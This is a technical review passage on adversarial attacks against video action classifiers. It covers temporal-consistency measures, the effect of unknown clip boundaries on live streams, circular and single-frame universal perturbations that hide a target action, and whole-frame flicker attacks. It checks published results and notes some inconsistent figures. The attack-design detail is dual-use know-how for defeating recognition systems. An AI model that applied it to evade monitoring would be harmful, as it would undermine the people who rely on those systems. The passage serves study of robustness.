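| Offsets on the four frames | Mean absolute change | Correlation with a copy shifted by one frame |
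|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | −1 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the changes are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2. The shifted copy, (0, 4, 0, 0), alters a different frame from the original, so their inner product is zero. All three perturbations have an l₂ norm of 4, so a budget on that norm does not distinguish between them.

The change from the last frame to the first matters because the perturbation repeats. The offsets (0, 1, 2, 3) rise by 1 per frame within the clip, but drop by 3 when the next repetition starts. The mean absolute change is 1.5 with that drop included and 1 without it.

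A correlation of 1 means that a classifier one frame out of step receives exactly the perturbation the attacker computed. At −1 it receives that perturbation with the sign reversed, and at 0 it receives an unrelated one. The correlation at a single offset does not fully describe consistency, since the alternating perturbation matches itself again at an offset of two frames.

Low correlation suggests that an attack may fail when misaligned, but does not prove that it will. Suppose the score of the correct class falls by a weighted sum of the four offsets. If every frame has a weight of 1, (4, 0, 0, 0) lowers the score by 4 however it is shifted, even though its correlation is zero. If the weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), as in a classifier that responds to changes in brightness, the alternating perturbation lowers the score by 8 when aligned and raises it by 8 when one frame out of step. A constant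 perturbation has the same effect wherever the clip starts, but this helps the attacker only if it fools the classifier, and it has no effect on this second one.

Li and colleagues used normalised correlation to compare the perturbations an attack added to the same frame when that frame appeared at different positions in a clip. They divided videos from the UCF-101 test set into clips at each of the 16 possible starting points and ran an iterative gradient attack separately on each version. The average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.47 for neighbouring positions and fell as low as 0.17 for distant ones. Around the middle of the clip, perturbations at positions two frames apart often correlated more strongly than those at neighbouring positions (0.43 for positions 7 and 9, against 0.40 for 7 and 8). This may be because most of C3D's pooling layers merge frames in pairs.

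These numbers show that the attack would have produced a quite different perturbation if the clip had started at a different point. Finding out whether the original perturbation would still have worked requires testing it on the classifier.

An attacker can also make a perturbation work at different offsets when it is neither the same in every frame nor very smooth over time. Pony and colleagues trained a whole-frame flicker under random shifts so that it would work at any offset, and it still changed by an average of 14% of the pixel range from one frame to the next.

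### When the picture moves

The perturbation in the four-frame example is uniform within each frame, so shifting it to follow the scene's motion would not change it. The example therefore cannot show the difference between staying the same across frames and following motion. Most perturbations vary from pixel to pixel, and for them the two properties can conflict.

A perturbation can stay constant across frames without following the motion in the video. If a fixed pattern is added to every frame from a panning camera, each pixel of the perturbation keeps its value, so its frame-to-frame change is 0 and its correlation with a time-shifted copy of itself is 1. But the scene moves behind the pattern as the camera pans.

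A perturbation that follows a moving object stays constant on the object but changes at each pixel. Suppose a dot moves one pixel to the right in each frame along a row of four pixels, and the attacker always adds 2 to the dot. Over four frames, the leftmost pixel receives (2, 0, 0, 0), the next one (0, 2, 0, 0), and so on. A smoothness penalty applied pixel by pixel would count this as flicker and push the attacker towards a pattern that stays fixed in the frame.

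One way to make a pattern follow objects is to compute it on one frame and carry it to the neighbouring frames along the optical flow. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) describes a method that does this to save computation while disrupting face detectors, with the aim of protecting people from deepfakes. The method relies on the hypothesis that a perturbation remains effective when moved because it is closely related to the image content, which also moves.

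This hypothesis is more plausible for a detector that examines each frame separately than for a video classifier. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only a frame's position in the clip led the attack to produce a very different perturbation for it. A pattern that follows the motion from one frame to another may therefore not suit the new frame's position in the clip.

### Warping one frame onto the next

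The usual measures of motion consistency come from video processing, where software that edits each frame separately often introduces flicker. They use optical flow to find where each pixel of the later frame was in the earlier one. Copying the values from those places, which is called warping, produces a prediction of the later frame. If the video is consistent, the prediction and the actual frame should be nearly equal.

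Some pixels have no counterpart to copy. When a person steps aside, the wall behind them appears for the first time, so any prediction for that area is wrong even in a perfect video. A mask removes such areas from the comparison. A common way to find them is to follow the flow from one frame to the other and back, and mask points that do not return close to where they started.

*Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) averages the squared differences between neighbouring frames over their unmasked pixels, then averages the results over all pairs. *Blind Video Temporal Consistency via Deep Video Prior* (2020) uses absolute differences and also compares every frame with the first, which reveals slow drift. If brightness rises by one step per frame, neighbouring frames differ by 1, but the sixteenth differs from the first by 15.

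Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureFool*, apply almost the same formula to adversarial videos and call the result the Temporal Inconsistency index, or TI. For two frames xₜ and xₘ, the error is

E(xₜ, xₘ) = (1 / HWC) · Σ O · |xₜ − W(xₘ)|

where W is the warp, O is the mask (0 for occluded pixels), and HWC is the number of values in a frame. The index averages this error over the clip:

TI = 1 / (2(T − 1)) · Σ [E(xₜ, x₁) + E(xₜ, xₜ₋₁)], for t from 2 to T

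A lower index means a more consistent video. However, the formula divides by the total number of values in the frame, whereas the two older measures divide by the number of unmasked pixels. If the mask covers half of each frame, this alone halves the index, so videos with a lot of movement may score better than they should.

The comparison with the first frame also makes the index depend on where the clip starts. On a motionless grey scene, the constant perturbation from the table above has a TI of 0, the alternating one has 3.33, and (4, 0, 0, 0) has 2.67. If the clip starts one frame later in the same repeating stream, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 4) and its TI falls to 1.33, although a viewer of the stream would see no difference.

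TI also measures the whole adversarial video, so its value reflects camera noise, lighting changes and errors in the estimated flow, which are present even without an attack. *ReToMe-VA* (2024), another attack on video classifiers, likewise warps each adversarial frame to the next and averages the squared error. Isolating the attacker's contribution would also require the clean video's index, which Tang and colleagues do not include in their tables.

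### Warping the perturbation itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, avoid this problem by warping the perturbation instead of the video. Their attack is aimed at models that answer questions about videos in words, but their measure, Normalized Flow Consistency (NFC), works for any perturbation:

NFC = 1 − ‖W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ‖₂ / ‖δₜ‖₂

The flow still comes from the video, and W moves the previous frame's perturbation along it. If the result matches the current perturbation exactly, NFC is 1. Unlike TI, NFC puts faint and strong attacks on the same scale, because it divides by the size of the current perturbation. The formula has no mask, so newly uncovered areas count as errors. It is also undefined for any frame the attacker leaves clean, so it is unsuitable for attacks that alter only a few frames.

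In the row of four pixels, a perturbation that moves with the dot has an NFC of 1. If it stays on the leftmost pixel while the picture moves right, the warp predicts (0, 2, 0, 0) but the actual perturbation is (2, 0, 0, 0). The difference has length 2.83 and the perturbation has length 2, so the NFC is 1 − 2.83/2 ≈ −0.41.

Zhang and colleagues report an NFC of 0.84 for their own attack, −0.53 for random noise, and −4.07 and −5.99 for two earlier attacks, AnyAttack and GCMA. The fixed pattern in the example above has a negative score but does not move, so negative scores don't justify their conclusion that the perturbations with those scores move against the content of the video. They also mark NFC as not applicable to two other attacks that apply fixed patterns, although the formula gives a fixed pattern a meaningful score, which is 1 if nothing in the video moves and usually less if the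 camera pans.

The lowest scores are also hard to explain by motion. If a perturbation has the same size on neighbouring frames after warping, their difference can be at most twice that size, so NFC cannot fall below −1. A score of −5.99 requires the previous frame's warped perturbation to be about six times as large as the current one. Either the perturbation's size varied greatly over time, or a few nearly clean frames dominated the average, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

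### What a stronger attack does to the index

Tang and colleagues also measured how TI changes with the strength of an attack. Their method takes an unrelated video, finds the frame with the most motion, and uses a trained network to extract a map of the features that matter most to that network. It then multiplies this map by a strength α and adds it to every frame of the video under attack. The method does not use the victim's gradients, so it is not a white-box attack, and its results are relevant here only for the measurement. (Maps taken from I3D fooled C3D on Kinetics-400 67% of the time, almost as often as the 70% for maps from a C3D network.)

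The results below are for C3D on 100 Kinetics-400 videos whose clean versions it classified correctly. SSIM is measured against the clean video.

| Strength α | Attack success rate | TI | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 6.0 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 10.6 | 0.39 |

Increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the success rate by 41 percentage points with little loss of similarity. Increasing it from 0.4 to 1.0 adds another 25 points, but nearly triples TI and more than halves SSIM. Tang and colleagues chose 0.4 for their main experiments. At full strength, their reported signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 72 steps out of 255, which would be obvious to any viewer.

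Their attack adds the same map to every frame, so the perturbation cannot flicker at any strength, except at pixels that reach the limits of the valid range. They interpret a high TI as flicker, but TI more likely rises with strength because a stronger still pattern stands out more against a moving scene. A strong pattern may also disturb the flow estimate. The perturbation is "motion-aligned", as they describe it, only in the sense that the map comes from a frame with a lot of motion. It does not move with anything in the video to which they add it, and its TI is low at α = 0.1 because it is faint.

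## Attacking a live stream when the clip boundaries are unknown

On a live stream, the attacker needs the perturbation for each frame by the time that frame passes. The attacker also does not know the clip boundaries, and more time would not solve that problem.

### The cost of computing a perturbation online

Li and colleagues give the computing time needed to attack each second of a live stream as f × b × n, where f is the frame rate, b is the time taken by one backward pass through the network, and n is the number of passes per optimisation. Suppose the stream runs at 30 frames a second, a pass takes 20 milliseconds, and each optimisation needs 20 passes. An attacker who runs a new optimisation for every frame needs 30 × 0.02 × 20 = 12 seconds of computing for each second of video.

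Running one optimisation for each non-overlapping 16-frame clip takes much less computing. A second of video contains 30/16 = 1.875 clips, and each takes 0.4 seconds, so one processor could keep up with the 0.75 seconds of computing needed per second of video. However, the gradient depends on all 16 frames, so the attack can't start until the clip has ended, and by then the classifier already has it. If neighbouring clips overlap by half, there are twice as many and the computing time rises to 1.5 seconds per second of video, which is too slow again.

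An attacker who controls the connection can delay the frames. In this example, the first frame of each clip would leave about 0.93 seconds late, because the clip takes 0.53 seconds to fill and the optimisation takes 0.4 seconds. The delay lets the attacker fit the perturbation to the action but, as Li and colleagues point out, the attacker still doesn't know where the clips begin. The 16 frames in the buffer might be the last 11 frames of one clip and the first 5 of the next. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the classifier cuts the extra video at unknown points too.

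With enough hardware, a delay might still be useful. The attacker could optimise the buffered frames against every clip they might belong to, with one possible clip starting at each frame. At 30 clips per second of video and 20 passes per clip, each second of video would again need 12 seconds of processing. Passes for different clips can run in parallel, so a dozen or so processors might be enough to keep up. The delay would have to be at least half a second, because the last clip that could contain a given frame ends 15 frames later. This estimate comes only from the processing-time formula, and it assumes that some perturbation works for all the possible clips at once.

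### Predicting the perturbation from past frames

The attacker could also try to predict what perturbation the coming frames will need. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this for any classifier whose input arrives as a stream. They describe a trade-off. At the start of a sample the attacker can still change everything but has seen nothing, and at the end the attacker has seen everything but can change nothing. Their attack uses a network g that keeps watching the input and computes the perturbation for time t from what it has received so far:

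rₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

Here d is the processing delay. They first run an ordinary attack offline on complete samples and record the perturbations it finds. They then train g, a recurrent network, to reproduce these perturbations from only the part of the sample that would have arrived in time. They prefer to imitate a deterministic attack, because a random one may find different perturbations for the same sample, leaving no single target for g to learn.

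Once the network g is trained, the attacker needs one forward pass instead of many backward passes. If g is slower than the stream, it can compute perturbations for several frames at once. At 30 frames a second, a network that takes 0.1 seconds per run would have to produce perturbations for at least three frames each time.

Gong and colleagues tested this method on a voice-command recogniser. There seems to be no equivalent for video classifiers, even from 2025 or 2026. Neighbouring video frames are usually similar, so an attacker should often be able to predict the next few. But in the formula above, x₁ is the first point of the sample that the classifier will receive, so using g requires knowing where the sample starts. Someone attacking a live video stream doesn't know this, and a network trained on aligned clips would produce perturbations for the wrong positions.

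Li and colleagues compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to the frames as they pass, which takes only one addition per pixel value during the stream. *ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks under time limits, points out the disadvantage that a perturbation prepared offline makes no use of what the attacker could observe in the stream.

### What a misaligned clip receives

Call the 16 frames of the repeating perturbation p₁ to p₁₆. If the classifier's clip begins k frames after the perturbation does, the clip receives

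pₖ₊₁, …, p₁₆, p₁, …, pₖ

At an offset of 5, for example, the first 11 frames of the clip carry p₆ to p₁₆ from one repetition, and the last 5 carry p₁ to p₅ from the next. The clip contains all 16 perturbation frames, but none is in the position the attacker computed it for.

Li and colleagues found that the perturbations for the same frame at positions 5 and 9 had an average correlation of only 0.39. They also noted, in the first version of their study, that the attack changed the first and last few frames of a clip more than the middle ones. An offset of 8 frames would put the strong changes in the middle and the weak ones at the ends.

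The success rate of a misaligned perturbation against C3D fell as the offset grew and recovered as the offset approached 15. The recovery is expected because the perturbation repeats every 16 frames, so an offset of 15 is the same as an offset of one frame in the other direction. On one clip of a person applying lipstick, a perturbation trained for aligned clips changed the label to "apply eye makeup" at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15, and failed at the other 12.

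The effect on a whole stream depends on the stride. If the clips lie end to end, every clip has the same offset, so the attacker is stuck with a good or bad one for as long as the system runs. On clips like the lipstick example, the chance of a good one is 4 in 16. If the clips overlap, the offset changes from one clip to the next. A stride of 8 alternates between two offsets, a stride of 4 goes through four, and a stride of 5 goes through all 16. The number of different offsets is 16 divided by the greatest common divisor of 16 and the stride. With a stride of 5, some clips will have a good offset and others will be misaligned, wherever the attacker starts.

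### Why shifting the training videos does not help

Li and colleagues trained the perturbation on videos cut at every possible point, but the boundary effect remained.

A simple classifier shows why. Suppose the score of the correct class is a weighted sum over the frames of the clip:

score = w₁(x₁ + p₁) + w₂(x₂ + p₂) + … + w₁₆(x₁₆ + p₁₆)

To make the perturbation work at any offset, the attacker has to shift it relative to the clip during training. Cutting the training video at different points helps the perturbation work on any part of an action, but it changes only the frames x₁ to x₁₆. The perturbation's contribution is still w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆, so p₁ is multiplied by w₁ in every training example. On a stream with an offset of 5, p₆ is multiplied by w₁ instead, a combination that never occurred in training.

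### A perturbation for unseen videos

Li and colleagues developed their attack in stages, beginning with an ordinary universal perturbation (UP). A generator network, G, turns a list of 100 random numbers, z, into a 16-frame perturbation. Its last layer limits all values to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 10 scales them to the budget of 10 steps in either direction.

During training, the generator's output was added to a clip and the result was passed to C3D, whose weights stayed fixed. Backpropagation carried the gradient through C3D and the perturbation to update the generator's weights. The setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce realistic pictures by trying to fool a second network, except that the second network would normally be trained too.

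The generator minimises

Σ −log[1 − Q(x + p)]

where p = G(z) is the perturbation, Q is the probability that C3D gives to the clip's correct class, and the sum runs over all training clips. If C3D is still 99% confident in the correct class, the clip adds 4.6 to the loss. If its confidence has fallen to 10%, the clip adds only 0.1. The generator therefore learns mainly from the clips that still resist. Since it has to find one perturbation for all of them, it cannot rely on the details of any particular video.

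When the class to hide was "apply lipstick" from UCF-101, the universal perturbation (UP) fooled C3D on 84.01% of aligned clips. It also reduced C3D's accuracy on clips from other classes from 91.8% to 45.2%. For example, C3D labelled archery as "swing" and a crawling baby as "cutting in kitchen".

### Leaving the other classes alone

Because the attacker perturbs the whole stream, the perturbation itself has to distinguish the target class from the others. Li and colleagues call one that does this a dual-purpose universal perturbation (DUP). They divide the training clips into a set T from the target class and a set S from all other classes, and minimise

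λ · Σ over T of −log[1 − Q(x + p)] + Σ over S of −log Q(x + p)

The first sum is the loss used for the UP, restricted to the target class, and the second is ordinary cross-entropy. When the classifier's confidence in the correct class is 90%, a lipstick clip adds 2.3 to the loss and any other clip adds 0.1. At 10% confidence, these values are swapped. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums, and an attacker who cares more about going unnoticed chooses a lower value.

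UCF-101 has about a hundred clips from other classes for every clip of someone applying lipstick, so the second sum would dominate if training used every clip equally. Li and colleagues kept only a tenth of the other clips and filled half of each training batch with clips from the target class.

On aligned clips, the DUP fooled C3D on 84.49% of the target class and left 88.03% of the other clips correctly classified. Training the perturbation to leave other classes correctly classified did not reduce its success on the lipstick clips. This is possible because the perturbation's effect depends on the video it is added to. The same values can lower the score for "apply lipstick" in one clip and barely change the score for "archery" in another.

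### Training on every cyclic shift

The DUP still suffers from the boundary effect. To remove it, Li and colleagues require every misaligned version of the perturbation to work too. Repeating the perturbation limits the number of versions. If it had only three frames, A, B and C, the stream would carry ABCABC…, and a three-frame clip could receive only ABC, BCA or CAB. A 16-frame perturbation has 16 of these cyclic shifts.

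Write Roll(p, o) for the perturbation shifted cyclically by o frames. The loss for the circular version, C-DUP, is the DUP loss added up over all the shifts:

Σ over o of { λ · Σ over T of −log[1 − Q(x + Roll(p, o))] + Σ over S of −log Q(x + Roll(p, o)) }

In practice, the attacker doesn't need to compute all 16 terms at every step. According to their conference slides, Li and colleagues rolled the perturbation by a random offset during training, which gives the same result on average. Because the offset is unpredictable, the generator must produce a perturbation that works reasonably well at every offset. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the starting frame, and overlapping clips cause no extra difficulty.

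For lipstick, the DUP changed noticeably from frame to frame, while the frames of the C-DUP looked much alike. The C-DUP changed more over time on the Jester hand gestures than on UCF-101, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater role of motion in Jester.

### One frame repeated throughout

Because the frames were similar, Li and colleagues tried a perturbation that does not change over time, the 2D-DUP. The generator produces one frame, the program copies it 16 times, and training uses the DUP loss. Because the copies are identical, the perturbation is automatically circular. The attacker stores 37,632 values instead of 602,112. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the pattern on transparent foil and stick it on the camera lens, which would not require access to the video connection.

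Against a linear classifier, a perturbation free to vary over time does not always do better than a constant one. For example, suppose a clip has four frames of one pixel each, and the attacker can offset each pixel by at most 2 in either direction. The offsets lower the correct class's score by their weighted sum, with weights (3, 1, 1, −1).

| Perturbation | Fall in score when aligned | At the other three offsets | Average |
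|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, −2) | 12 | −4, 4 and 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 8, 8 and 8 | 8 |

The varying perturbation is the best possible one for aligned clips, but at one offset it raises the correct class's score instead of lowering it. Across all offsets, each weight is multiplied by each value of the perturbation once, so the total effect is the sum of the weights times the sum of the values. Within the limit, this second sum is largest in magnitude when every frame has the same extreme value. The same holds for each pixel of a real video separately, so for a linear classifier, no perturbation has a better average over all offsets than one repeated frame.

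C3D is not linear, so this doesn't show how well the 2D-DUP works against it. But this helps explain why the frames of the C-DUP for lipstick were so similar, and it means any advantage of the C-DUP over the 2D-DUP must come from the non-linear part of the network's response.

### The results on lipstick and two hand gestures

Li and colleagues tested one UCF-101 class and two Jester gestures, each with its own perturbations. They picked "sliding hand right" because Jester has a similar gesture, sliding two fingers right. The table gives the share of target clips that C3D misclassified and the share of clips from other classes that it still classified correctly.

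| Target class and perturbation | Target class misclassified | Other classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Apply lipstick** | | |
| DUP, aligned | 84.49% | 88.03% |
| DUP, average over offsets | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| C-DUP, average over offsets | 84% | 87.52% |
| 2D-DUP | 87.58% (?) | 83.37% (?) |
| **Sliding hand right** | | |
| DUP, average over offsets | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| C-DUP, average over offsets | 85.14% | 81.03% |
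| 2D-DUP | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| **Shaking hand** | | |
| DUP, average over offsets | 57.78% (?) | not given |
| C-DUP, average over offsets | 79.03% | 57.78% (?) |
| 2D-DUP | 70.92% | 54.83% |

Misalignment with the clip boundaries moderately weakens the DUP for lipstick. The DUP, which is made without regard to alignment, still fools C3D on about 67% of the clips on average over the 15 misaligned offsets, or 68.26% with the aligned case included. The C-DUP recovers almost all of the loss and is only slightly weaker than the DUP when both are aligned.

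The effect is much larger for "sliding hand right". The DUP was slightly ahead of the C-DUP on aligned clips, but its average over all offsets was almost 33 points lower. That fits the difference between the datasets, because a classifier that relies on the order of frames should be more sensitive to the order of the perturbation. Li and colleagues made this comparison fairer by setting λ to 1.5 for the DUP and 1 for the C-DUP, so that both perturbations left about the same share of other gestures intact.

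For both lipstick and "sliding hand right", repeating a single frame worked about as well as the C-DUP. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similar actions among the possible wrong labels. To make the classifier mistake a sliding hand for two sliding fingers, the attacker only has to change how the hand looks, not how it moves, and a fixed pattern can do that.

"Shaking hand" has no such neighbour, and the C-DUP beat the 2D-DUP there by 8 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker had to disturb the motion, which a still pattern does less effectively. But this is weak evidence for a general rule about motion, because it comes from only one gesture, which Jester's makers classify as static.

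The lipstick figures are also based on little data. The UCF-101 test set has 3,783 videos in 101 classes, or about 37 per class, and many come from the same recordings. A difference of three or four points could come from one or two videos. The Jester figures are steadier because there are about 550 test clips per gesture. Li and colleagues say that other target classes gave similar results on UCF-101 but don't report those results. All the tests used C3D.

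### Figures that appear under two labels

The question marks in the table come from contradictions in the paper. Li and colleagues first report that the C-DUP on lipstick gets 84% for the target class and 87.52% for the others. When they later compare it with the 2D-DUP, they swap the two numbers, giving 87.52% for the target class. The 2D-DUP's 87.58% and 83.37% look almost identical to the swapped pair, and they conclude that the two perturbations perform about equally well.

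If Li and colleagues reversed only the C-DUP pair, the 2D-DUP hides lipstick slightly better than the C-DUP and disturbs the other classes about four points more. If they reversed both pairs, the 2D-DUP reaches 83.37% on the target class and 87.58% on the others, and does indeed match the C-DUP almost exactly. In either case, repeating a single perturbation frame hides lipstick from C3D more than 80% of the time.

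The other contradiction matters more. For "shaking hand", Li and colleagues first give 57.78% as the DUP's success rate on the target class, and later as the share of other gestures still classified correctly under the C-DUP. At least one of these is probably a copying error, and the 2018 version contains the same text. The later use seems more likely to be right, because Li and colleagues say that both perturbations did worse on this gesture, especially with the other classes, and 57.78% is close to the 54.83% reported for the 2D-DUP. If the later use is right, the DUP's success rate on the target class is unknown, and so is the size of the C-DUP's advantage there.

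It would also mean that the C-DUP for "shaking hand" made C3D misread more than two in five of the other gestures, compared with about one in ten without a perturbation. Li and colleagues call the remaining stealth "reasonably high", but it's hard to agree, because the plain UP, which they had dropped for disturbing other classes too much, left 45.2% of the clips from other classes intact on UCF-101, not so far below 57.78%. The C-DUP clearly solves the alignment problem on the two other targets, but the published figures do not show that it can hide a gesture with no close neighbour without disturbing the rest.

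### When the classifier skips frames

C3D uses every frame of a clip. If a classifier skips frames, it receives a sequence of perturbation frames that the C-DUP was not trained on. This follows from counting frame positions, not from an experiment.

Suppose a classifier also takes 16 frames but keeps only every fourth, so each clip spans 64 frames of the stream. The attacker repeats p₁ to p₁₆ as before. A clip that begins on p₁ receives

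p₁, p₅, p₉, p₁₃, p₁, p₅, p₉, p₁₃, …

If a 16-frame perturbation, p₁ to p₁₆, repeats over the stream, a 16-frame clip that samples every fourth frame may receive only p₁, p₅, p₉ and p₁₃, each four times. If the clip begins one frame later, it receives p₂, p₆, p₁₀ and p₁₄ instead. Neither sequence is a cyclic shift of p₁ to p₁₆, so cyclic training at interval 1 does not guarantee that either will work.

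The same count for other intervals, again with a repeating pattern of 16 frames, gives these results:

| Sampling interval | Distinct perturbation frames in a 16-frame clip | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | as trained |
| 2 | 8, each twice | every second frame |
| 3 | 16 | p₁, p₄, p₇, … |
| 4 | 4, each four times | every fourth frame |
| 16 | 1, sixteen times | the same frame throughout |

At a sampling interval of 3, the classifier receives all the perturbation frames, but in an order that never occurred in training. At an interval of 16, it receives the same perturbation frame repeatedly, and the clip's starting point determines which one. The attack could then work well for some starting points and fail completely for others.

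Skipping frames should do little harm to a C-DUP whose frames are nearly identical, as on UCF-101, but it could matter a lot for the more variable C-DUPs on Jester. With the 2D-DUP, the classifier receives the same 16 copies of the perturbation at any interval. Its success might still change, because the video frames beneath it are further apart and show more movement.

A white-box attacker who knows the sampling interval can avoid the problem. If the interval is 4, the attacker trains a C-DUP on clips sampled at that interval, then holds each perturbation frame for four frames of the stream (p₁, p₁, p₁, p₁, p₂, p₂, p₂, p₂, and so on). Wherever the clip begins, each sampled frame carries the next perturbation frame, so the classifier always receives one of the cyclic shifts from training. The pattern repeats every 64 frames instead of every 16.

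This doesn't help an attacker who wants one perturbation for several models with different intervals, or whose target chooses frames irregularly. Video language models select frames in widely different ways. Some sample at equal intervals, some choose frames where the scene changes, and some use a learned measure of importance. Zhang and colleagues, who note these differences, warn that perturbing only specific frames may fail against a model that selects others. A pattern held for exactly four frames has a similar weakness, because with irregular sampling the classifier may receive some perturbation frames twice and miss others. Even a change of frame rate can make it miss some, since software that converts 30 frames a second to 25 by dropping one frame in six also drops one in six perturbation frames. Repeating a single perturbation frame again avoids the problem.

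### Offset tolerance in later attacks and newer models

Later attacks also train over shifts. Pony and colleagues do so for their whole-frame flicker. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, do so for an attack that needs no access to the target model. They build the perturbation from procedural noise, a type of pattern used for textures in computer graphics. Using a surrogate model, they tune a few parameters, such as how quickly the pattern varies across the picture and over time, so that the perturbation works under all time shifts.

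Generating this noise takes about 0.015 seconds per frame, and a stream at 30 frames a second allows 0.033 seconds, so the attacker can produce it during the attack instead of storing a clip of it. This counts as online generation only in a limited sense, because the noise does not depend on what the video shows.

*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) claims the same tolerance for a perturbation computed with image classifiers alone. Its training makes neighbouring perturbation frames as different as possible, rather than repeating one frame. The claim is still reasonable, because an image classifier processes each frame separately and no frame is tied to a position in a clip. The paper also claims that the perturbation works for videos of any length, which may not be true of a pattern trained for 16-frame clips. By contrast, Tang and colleagues add one fixed map to every frame, so their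 perturbation is the same at every offset, like the 2D-DUP.

No one seems to have tested offset tolerance on the newest classifiers. Results on C3D may not hold for a video transformer that forms each token from two consecutive frames. An offset of 2 would keep each pair of perturbation frames together, while an offset of 1 would split every pair and join p₁₆ to p₁. An attack trained for aligned clips might therefore work better at even offsets than at odd ones. Training a C-DUP on the transformer itself would include both even and odd offsets.

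*Context-Enhanced Memory-Refined Transformer for Online Action Detection* (Pang, Sener and Yao, 2025) describes current systems that label actions as they happen by combining a short-term memory of recent frames with a long-term memory of earlier ones. If the short-term memory moves forward with every new frame, each perturbation frame passes through every position in it, as with a sliding window at a stride of 1. An attack that depends on alignment would then succeed only briefly, when the frames lined up, and smoothing over time could remove the effect. The long-term memory might help the attacker, because it would hold perturbed frames from well before the action began. Cyclic training on 16-frame clips covers neither condition, so an attacker would have to include the memory in training and run the perturbation long enough to fill it.

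## Whole-frame flicker and the cost of smoothness

The single repeated frame of Li and colleagues has fine detail across the picture and never changes over time. Pony and colleagues instead add the same three offsets, one each for red, green and blue, to every pixel in a frame, and change the offsets from frame to frame. The whole picture shifts in brightness and colour, which a viewer might mistake for a change in the lighting or a quirk of the camera.

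Their version of I3D takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, so a perturbation that can change each color channel of each pixel independently has 13,547,520 values. The flicker has 270, one for each of the three color channels in each frame.

Changing every pixel in a frame by the same offset makes the attack weaker than changing each pixel separately within the same limit. To a first approximation, a small offset changes the loss by the offset times the sum of the derivatives it covers, and positive and negative derivatives cancel. In the linear example with two frames of two pixels, where the score was 0.5a − 0.2b + 0.3c + 0.1d, choosing the sign of each pixel's change separately lowered the score by 0.11. With one offset per frame and the same limit of 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07. In I3D, each offset covers 50,176 pixels instead of two, so much more can cancel.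 But 270 values leave little room to fit the details of particular videos, and Pony and colleagues say that a small number of training examples is enough.

### A loss that stops once the label has changed

The attack minimises

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + ℓ

where D₁ and D₂ are penalties on the size and the unsteadiness of the flicker, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, and ℓ is the loss on the classifier's output, averaged over the training videos. The loss depends only on the gap between two probabilities:

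g = p(correct class) − p(most likely wrong class) + m

ℓ = max(0, min(g²/m, g))

The margin m is the lead the attacker wants the wrong class to have. Pony and colleagues set it to 0.05. If the correct class has 60% and the best wrong class 30%, g is 0.35 and so is the loss. When the two classes are level, the loss is 0.05. Once the wrong class leads by three percentage points, g is 0.02 and the loss is 0.02²/0.05 = 0.008. At a lead of five points or more, the loss is zero and the optimiser only reduces and smooths the flicker.

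The squared part is there because an abrupt switch between success and failure kept the optimisation from settling. In one run, the flicker grew until the label changed at iteration 40. It then shrank, and by iteration 600 the wrong class led by almost exactly five points.

An attack that stops this early should leave the wrong label with a low probability, and a later experiment found that it does. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, recorded the probability of the wrong label on Kinetics-400 videos after several attacks. Under PGD, it averaged between 92% and 99% on four classifiers. Under flicker, it averaged 39% on MViT, 37% on X3D, 12% on SlowFast and 6% on CSN. (The SlowFast mean and standard deviation are identical to those for a one-frame attack, so they may be a copying error.) Tests on single clips count these low-probability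 labels as full successes, but on a live stream, smoothing could easily remove the wrong label's narrow lead.

### Thickness and roughness

The size penalty D₁ is the mean squared offset over all frames and colours. D₂ is the sum of two other means, that of the squared change from each frame to the next and that of the squared second difference, δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁, which measures how much that change varies from one step to the next. Both terms of D₂ treat the first frame as following the last.

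The table gives the three means for some four-frame flickers in a single colour.

| Offsets on the four frames | Squared size | Squared change | Squared second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The squared change separates the steady pattern from the others, but gives the slow swing in the second row the same value as the single flash in the third. The second difference penalises the flash more than the swing. Pony and colleagues associate the squared change with visible flickering and the second difference with scintillation, meaning sudden spikes.

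The reported results use absolute values instead of squares. Thickness is the mean absolute offset and roughness is the mean absolute change between neighbouring frames, both as percentages of the pixel range. A thickness of 1% is an average offset of about 2.6 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

A smoother flicker usually has to be thicker, meaning that its offsets are larger on average. Suppose the score of the correct class falls by a weighted sum of four offsets, one per frame, with weights (3, 1, 1, −1), and the attacker needs a fall of 4. The pattern with the smallest squared size is proportional to the weights, about (1, 0.33, 0.33, −0.33). Its mean absolute offset is 0.5 and its mean absolute change is 0.67. The offsets (1, 1, 1, 1) also lower the score by 4 and don't change between frames, but their mean absolute offset is 1, twice as large.

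### Which of two flickers a viewer would notice

Pony and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off on a video of someone juggling balls, which they chose because it was hard to attack. They computed one flicker with only the size penalty and another with only the roughness penalty, and both fooled I3D. In the supplement, they did the same with a video that needed much less flicker.

| Video and penalty | Thickness | Roughness |
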